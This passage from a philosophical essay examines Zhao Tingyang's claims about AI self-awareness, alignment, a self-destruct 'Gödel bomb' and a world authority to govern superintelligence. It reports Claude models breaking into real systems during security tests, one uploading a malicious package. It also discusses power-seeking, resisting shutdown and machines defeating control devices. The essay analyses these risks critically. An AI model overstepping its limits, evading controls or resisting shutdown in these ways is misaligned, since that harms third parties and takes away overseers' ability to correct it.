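Zhao can still appeal to his definition of creation as the discovery of new problems and concepts. Rearranging what is already known, he says, is only "work". Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, and a human mathematician guided the effort to prove it, so the proof does not show a machine setting its own problems. But this standard is so high that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, was also only working, since Pierre de Fermat had posed the problem three centuries before. Zhao accepts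 that most human thinking is work too. If so, a machine could do nearly all the thinking people do and still count as uncreative, so its lack of creativity would be no reason to think it harmless.

Zhao has also changed his test for awareness. He once argued that language carries the capacity for self-reflection, so a machine that could answer questions with a human level of thought should be recognized as an aware, thinking being. He now says that AI speaks more correctly than at least 95% of people, but compares it to someone who has a coded message and no codebook. In his view, it has grasped how words relate to one another but not the world they refer to.

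Zhao may be right to give up conversation as a test of self-awareness, since a model that learns from human writing will sound aware whether or not it is. But he has no usable replacement. He acknowledges that nobody knows how reflexivity arises in humans, so nobody would know what to look for in a machine.

### Whether unaware machines stay under control

The premise that matters most for safety is that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness. Zhao contradicts this premise in the same interview by saying that people have invented technologies they cannot control, beginning with nuclear weapons, which are not self-aware.

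Events in 2026 tested the premise on AI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

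Nobody has shown that these models are self-aware, and self-awareness isn't needed to explain what they did. They were good at their task and gave too little weight to signs that real people would bear the consequences. The break-ins do not show that humans had lost the power to switch the models off, and a human mistake made them possible. But a weaker model with the same faulty connection would not have broken into anything. Greater ability turned a configuration error into an intrusion, and Zhao's argument does not allow for that. He could answer that the models may be self-aware, but then an existential upgrade would have happened without anyone designing it, which he thinks unlikely.

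The usual case for taking superintelligence seriously starts from an AI's goals, and whether the AI is aware makes little difference to it. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise the case as the worry that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them for any goal, including some that might require destroying humanity. The harm could be intentional or accidental. On this view, the danger depends on what the AI aims at, how capable it is, and whether anybody can correct it.

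Zhao has one good reason to treat self-awareness separately. A self-aware machine could form goals that nobody gave it, whereas a tool's goals come from its makers, who can in principle inspect and change them. This contrast is weaker for trained models, which can acquire tendencies that nobody chose. According to Guancha, Pachocki concedes that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align such systems. If Zhao's warning applied only to self-aware machines, it would not cover the dangerous machines that people are more likely to build first.

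### The case against alignment

Most researchers who worry about AI having the wrong goals want to align it, which means making its goals and conduct accord with human intentions or values. Zhao thinks that aligning AI with human values could make it more dangerous. Li Qiang (2025) reports in China Youth Daily that Zhao made this argument at a Tsinghua University forum in June 2025, where he began by asking whether AI needs to align with humans at all. Zhao said that humans have done all the evil on Earth and that no other living thing has done harm beyond its biological needs.

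The news site The Paper published an edited transcript on 4 July 2025 under the title *人工智能的伦理与思维之限* ("The ethical and thinking limits of AI"). In a translation posted by nfultz (2026), Zhao warns that aligning AI with human nature and values carries "a risk of human species suicide". He argues that human nature is selfish, greedy and cruel, and that almost every religion tells people to restrain their desires. In his view, AI lacks the selfish genes of carbon-based life, so it starts out closer to the old Chinese ideal of a fundamentally good nature. If people align it with themselves, it may learn to be dangerous by imitating them.

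Zhao had argued earlier that people hold conflicting values, so a machine that adopted one set would oppose the people who held another. He also thought that a machine with emotions and values might make human conflicts worse, and that a superintelligence would treat a moral code that served only humans as a virus and delete it. He therefore hoped that any superintelligence would have no desires or values, a state he compared to the Buddha's. At Tsinghua he added that ethics often fails to restrain humans when they can profit by ignoring it, so it could hardly restrain AI. He said that what matters is whether people keep the ability to control AI.

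Other speakers at the forum disagreed. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said that some models could already deceive people, and that alignment and better ways to evaluate AI were urgent. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed with Zhao that aligning AI to humans was wrong, but wanted a joint alignment in which human values would also have to evolve.

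### Values and conduct

Zhao's argument confuses what people do with what they value. A man who cheats his business partner usually still thinks cheating is wrong, and he certainly does not want a machine to cheat him. If almost every religion demands restraint, as Zhao says, then restraint is one of the things humans value. An AI aligned with those values would have reason not to copy human greed.

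Xu Yingjin, in *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, argues that an aligned system must do some of this sorting, protecting assumptions that reflect cultural differences and screening out plainly harmful biases. Xu defines a bias as an assumption that someone clings to despite striking counterexamples, and doubts that current language models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can tell biases from cultural assumptions. This objection applies to the present technology and doesn't undermine the goal.

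Others would align AI to a moral standard instead of anyone's existing habits. Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu, in *人工智能价值对齐的目标：自然正义*, propose a rule from game theory, under which an agent should treat every encounter as one round of an endless series of similar ones, cooperate in the first round, repay others in kind after that, and make amends if it has cheated. This resembles Zhao's own imitation test, which favours strategies that still work when everybody adopts them. Oddly, Zhao does not consider teaching a machine the principles that he believes peoples with different values could all accept.

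A more practical problem is that AI imitates people before anyone tries to align it. Language models learn from human writing, both kind and cruel, and Zhao himself says that human thought and information are currently AI's entire resource. Developers then use alignment training to suppress the worst of what the models learned. Without that training, the models would still imitate people, including their cruelty. Zhao's argument is therefore a better objection to training on human writing than to alignment.

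A machine without values is not necessarily safe either, because it has no reason to refuse an order to design a weapon. Zhao said at Tsinghua that AI should be safe as long as people do not incite it to crime, but some people will. In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, Xie sees danger in the same lack of values that Zhao welcomes. AI can work out the means to an end but cannot judge whether the end is worth pursuing, so people may misuse it with catastrophic results.

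### Power without selfish genes

Some writers raise a further objection to the claim that AI is harmless because it has no selfish genes. They fear that competition between AI systems would breed selfish ones, much as evolution bred selfish animals. cdkg, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, recommends a paper that finds serious problems with using evolution to argue that alignment must fail. But a machine can have reason to seek power even if selection did not make it selfish.

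A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it guards the piece because losing it would make winning harder. Similarly, almost any long-term goal would be easier for an AI to reach if it had more money and more computers and nobody could switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. This is a tendency, and a machine with a small task and a firm limit on its means might never show it. But a machine that does show it could do great harm without being cruel. At the forum, Zeng gave the example of a superintelligence telling humans that, since they had never protected ants, it saw no reason to protect humans.

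Zhao relies on similar reasoning when he predicts that a superintelligence would delete its moral code to gain freedom. A machine with no desires would have no reason to delete the code. If it wants to, it has interests of its own that no gene gave it, and leaving out human values has not made it safe. Zhao also can't easily claim both that the machine would discard whatever values people gave it and that those values would make it a killer. He would have to explain why it would discard human morality but keep human greed.

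Zhao's doubt that ethics would restrain AI has the same weakness. Humans break their own rules largely because of selfish drives, which he says AI lacks. If he is right, human rule-breaking is poor evidence that ethics would fail to restrain a machine.

Zhao illustrates the danger with the Monkey King of the novel *Journey to the West*, a rebel so strong that the gods still feared him after they had shut him under a mountain. He stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood. Zhao reasonably takes the story as a warning against creating such a being. But the story also counts against his preference for control rather than ethics, because a change in character made the Monkey King safe after imprisonment had failed to.

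## Safeguards and a world authority over AI

Zhao trusts control more than ethics, so he needs a way to control a machine that is stronger than its makers. Ding summarises three conditions that Zhao set in his 2018 essay for living safely with a superintelligence: people would need practically unlimited energy, the machine would need a built-in device that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own program, and the world would need a Tianxia system.

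### Energy and the Gödel bomb

Zhao includes energy because machines and people both need it and might fight over it. He has in mind very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion. Plentiful energy would remove one motive for conflict, but only while supply stayed ahead of demand. If a machine's consumption doubled every year, it would need about a thousand times as much energy after ten years. Zhao also observes that some goods, such as power and status, lose their value once everyone has them. Even with plentiful energy, a superintelligence and a government would still be rivals if both wanted the final say.

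Zhao suggests a self-destruct device called the Gödel bomb, which he presents as a philosopher's fancy and leaves scientists to judge. If the machine tried to change or delete its basic program or the device itself, the bomb would irreversibly destroy the machine. Zhao named it after Gödel's theorem. He reasoned that every system has a gap it cannot close, so even a machine able to reflect on itself could not remove a device structured like such a gap.

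The theorem offers no such protection. A stronger system can prove a sentence that a weaker one cannot, and Zhao's super-Turing machine can by definition change its own rules. Deleting a program is also different from proving a theorem. The trigger would be hard to define too. A trained model changes whenever it learns, so a strict trigger would destroy the machine for learning, while a loose one might miss a dangerous change.

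Zhao himself saw other weaknesses. A machine that could examine itself might find an unforeseen way around human programming. He also supposed that a superintelligence could be as prone to mental disorder as people are, so it might go mad and destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for everything. He concluded that no program could be foolproof and that the only sure protection was to forbid anyone to build an all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

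Zhao nevertheless kept a self-destruct mechanism among the safety conditions in his 2022 book on AI, according to Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. In April 2025, *ASI* (Yang, 2025), a report by a team under the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng, still listed "designing Gödel bombs" among the philosophical responses to superintelligence. Five months later, Yang wrote in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) that the bomb's proposer had abandoned it. The abstract gives no reason, but the most likely one is the one Zhao had already given, that a clever machine might defeat the device and a deranged one might set it off.

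Yang wants a superintelligence to switch itself off instead. When people ordered it to shut down, it would treat human beings as ends in themselves and obey, without trying to dissuade them or copying itself to survive. In a later article in *Social Sciences in China*, Yang compares this to human self-sacrifice and prefers it to the Gödel bomb, which he expects to fail. But his proposal relies on the machine's values, and a machine that reliably put humans first would already be safe in the respect that worries Zhao. Yang still has to explain how anyone would give a machine that principle and check that the machine had accepted it.

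In June 2026 Zhao recommended Yang's new book on superintelligence, adding, with no exception for his own strategy, that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective" (quoted in Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026)). Without the bomb, his plan depends mostly on prohibition, which someone has to enforce.

### Why Zhao wants an authority above states

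Zhao bases the prohibition on *shengsheng*, an idea from the ancient *Book of Changes* that means roughly the continued flourishing of life. He points out that the inventions the book describes, such as fishing nets, farm tools and boats, all helped people to survive. He takes survival to be both the purpose and the limit of invention. He argues that nobody should develop a technology that could destroy the species or civilisation, whatever its benefits, because we must not gamble with human existence.

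Taken strictly, this rule forbids too much. It applies no matter how unlikely the destruction is, and giving up a technology can be a gamble too. A world that renounced genetic engineering, which Zhao considers as risky as AI, might lack a vaccine in a terrible pandemic. The rule is more plausible for a self-aware superintelligence, if Zhao is right that people could never regain control of it.

Zhao does not expect ethics to enforce the rule once capital, technology and political power have combined. He argues that individual rationality does not add up to collective rationality. Each company or state may reason correctly about its own gain, yet together they keep developing what endangers everyone. Zhao thinks that existing methods of public choice, including democracy, cannot solve this problem. He concludes that the world needs a constitution and a political system able to enforce it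 against both states and capital.

A game between two developers, A and B, illustrates the argument. Each can race to build a superintelligence or wait until somebody knows how to make one safe. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. If a world authority takes 2 points from anyone who races, racing brings A 2 instead of 3 if B waits, and −1 instead of 0 if B races. A then does better by waiting in either case, and so does B.

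These numbers leave out the danger Zhao fears most, a disaster that would also harm the winner. Let that disaster count as −16 points and *p* be the chance that racing causes it. If B waits, racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* to A, which is less than the 3 points for waiting whenever *p* is above 5%. A developer that puts the risk at 10% will therefore wait if it is sure its rival is waiting too. If the rival races, the disaster may happen anyway, so A might as well try to win.

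A developer who believes Zhao's warning needs reliable information about its rival more than it needs a threat of punishment. One who puts the risk at 1% will still race unless somebody stops it, so coercion is needed largely for developers who do not believe the warning. If Zhao could persuade every developer that a self-aware machine would probably end human existence, inspectors might be enough.

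Zhao also overstates the general claim about rationality. Citizens who would each rather not pay tax still vote for taxes that everyone must pay, because they want roads and hospitals. If separate interests could never produce a common rule, states could never agree to set up Tianxia either. States that could agree to set up Tianxia could presumably also agree to a more limited arrangement.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world and the alternative of treaties

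In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn beneficial or mixed balls, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If it does, Bostrom argues, civilisation will need much stronger preventive policing and global governance to survive.

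Preventive policing is meant to guard against technologies that would let a few individuals cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from household materials. Global governance is meant for cases where states have an incentive to do something ruinous, such as striking first in an arms race.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on self-aware machines or a theory of coexistence, so it avoids most of the objections to Zhao's account of AI. It is also more cautious, because Bostrom does not claim to know that there is a technology waiting to be discovered that would by default destroy civilization. He acknowledges that catching everyone who might try to cause such destruction would require very extensive surveillance, and that a world government could become a lasting tyranny. Zhao says much less about that danger, even though his critics have pressed him on who would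 govern.

Bostrom's distinction also exposes a gap in Zhao's plan, which leaves domestic affairs to states. This division of powers might work as long as only a few governments and large companies could build a superintelligence, because they would need data centres that inspectors could find. If a small group could do it on ordinary computers, the world authority would have to either abandon that division and monitor private computers in every country, or trust each state to monitor its own, as treaties already do.

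Treaties could supply much of what is needed in the race example. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants around the world, and members can penalise a state that cheats. A similar agreement on AI could cover large data centres. But *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found governments and experts divided over military AI. Some wanted to borrow from arms control, some wanted a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and others wanted rules for how the technology develops. Zhu and colleagues expected no single proposal to prevail soon.

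Countries can also leave treaties. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, describe this as a general weakness of agreements that states make under pressure, since a state may leave once it is strong enough. A Tianxia that countries joined voluntarily would have the same weakness.

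The best reason to want more than a treaty is that a single breach might be irreversible. After North Korea's nuclear test, other governments still had time for sanctions and talks. They might have no such time after somebody built a superintelligence that nobody could control, so an authority that could close a laboratory beforehand would be more useful than one that could only punish a country afterwards. This supports giving an authority power over a few kinds of AI research. States could create that authority by treaty without adopting the rest of Tianxia.

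### Technology as a means to Tianxia

Zhao has said that new technology could help bring about Tianxia, but he also wants Tianxia to restrain technology. These claims are compatible if they concern different technologies. A world institution could use satellites and communication networks, which do not need to be self-aware, to check that its members kept the rules. Most states similarly use computers to enforce laws about computers.

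A more troublesome problem is that Zhao's authority has to exist before anyone builds a superintelligence, but the same companies and governments are developing both the useful technologies and the dangerous ones. If they finish the dangerous ones first, Tianxia will come too late, and Zhao gives no reason to expect them to finish the useful ones first.

Zhao also gives a reason to fear a world authority that governs with advanced technology. He predicts that a privileged few may keep the means of extending life and increasing intelligence for themselves. They would never grow old and make way for others, so everyone else would live under what he calls a new form of slavery, free in daily life but shut out of power. Or the majority might revolt, and humanity might perish in that war before any superintelligence could rule it. Such a privileged class would have much to gain from controlling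 the world authority.

Confucian improvement should rule out this outcome, but Zhao also believes that the best things are always scarce and that no society can distribute status and power equally. For example, even if a world institution required companies to sell a drug to everyone, it could not give everyone a seat on the committee that decides which drugs are safe.

### Whether self-aware machines would be outsiders

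The principle of "no outside" creates a harder problem for Zhao. It forbids treating anyone as a born enemy, yet he wants the world authority to prevent self-aware machines from existing at all. His main answer is that people who never create a superintelligence exclude nobody, just as a couple who decide against having children do not wrong a child.

That answer fails if somebody builds a self-aware machine anyway. Zhao holds that relations determine what a being is, so he cannot easily exclude the machine for being made of silicon. His revised golden rule, which forbids doing to others what *they* would not want, also counts against the Gödel bomb, because a self-aware machine would hardly want a device inside it that destroyed it for changing its mind.

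Humans have a selfish reason to take this seriously. Relational rationality protects only those who can retaliate, and humans would be weaker than a superintelligence. They would therefore need it to accept the moral demand that the strong include the weak, but they would be badly placed to ask for this after refusing to apply the same demand to machines.

Zhao has taken a step towards including machines. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Zhao has applied his concept of "trans-subjectivity" (a kind of understanding between different cultural communities) to AI agents. This is a way to think about communicating with machines, but it does not settle whether they may belong to a world institution.

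Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, goes much further with an idea he calls value symbiosis. He thinks today's limited AI cannot fully grasp human values because so much of what people know is unwritten skill, such as how to lift a frail patient gently. To acquire such knowledge, he argues, AI would need a vulnerable body and a stake in its own survival. But such a machine would develop its own values, and people could no longer simply align it with theirs.

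He therefore proposes two principles for designing it. The first is mutual benefit, in which humans and machines would each depend on the other's flourishing for their own. The second is mutual recognition, in which each would value the other for its own sake and not just for its usefulness. Xia adds recognition because people also fight over religion and ideology, and he thinks machines with values might do the same.

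Mutual benefit is close to Confucian improvement, and Xia's practical suggestions are relevant to Zhao's energy condition. In ecology, two species that compete for the same resources in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Xia therefore suggests that machines should prefer deserts while people keep the sunny plains, and that people should produce the electricity machines run on. These suggestions are more realistic than unlimited energy because they reduce competition without assuming that supply can never run short.

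But the arrangement looks unstable. A superintelligence could learn to run power stations, and Xia's remedy is to keep it from becoming more general than humans, in which case it would not quite be a superintelligence. He also has machines carry bricks and sweep floors while people write poetry and do philosophy, and a being with intrinsic value might object to that. Most seriously, the vulnerable body that is supposed to make the machine understand people would also give it the interest in survival that Zhao fears.

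Other Chinese philosophers have looked for terms on which humans and machines could live together. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that the two could form a harmonious society. Yang and colleagues propose an "intelligent contract" between humans and machines, in which a monitoring system would suspend a conflict and refer it to people to decide. This keeps humans in charge but makes them judges in their own disputes, so a machine with interests of its own would have reason to reject the contract.

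### China's proposals for governing AI

Most of the work applying Tianxia to AI is by Zhao himself. Zhou reviews the idea sympathetically and hopes it will work in practice as well as in theory. Yang reports Zhao's view that limits on AI require global political cooperation, but looks for solutions in contracts and the machine's own ethics.

The Chinese government has made its own proposals, some in language similar to Zhao's. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026), a survey of Chinese thinking on AI ethics, quotes official norms from 2021 that call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness". In a 2022 position paper, the foreign ministry committed China to "a community with a shared future for humankind" in AI. Harmony is a central idea in Confucianism, so the shared vocabulary is not evidence that Zhao influenced the officials.

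Zhao wants a body that can overrule its members, whereas China's government has proposed one through which they would cooperate. The same position paper asks governments to develop ethical systems for AI "suited to their national conditions", which leaves each state in charge of its own rules. China followed it with a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025. Geopolitechs (2025) reported that China's premier also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, to promote wider access to AI, joint innovation and joint governance.

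At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026) present China's technological strength as the basis for its role in governance. One of their examples is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone may download. Free access spreads the benefits of AI, as Confucian improvement requires, but no authority can recall a model once people everywhere have copies. Zhao's world authority could order a Chinese laboratory to stop work before releasing anything, whereas a system based on consensus would leave that decision to Beijing.
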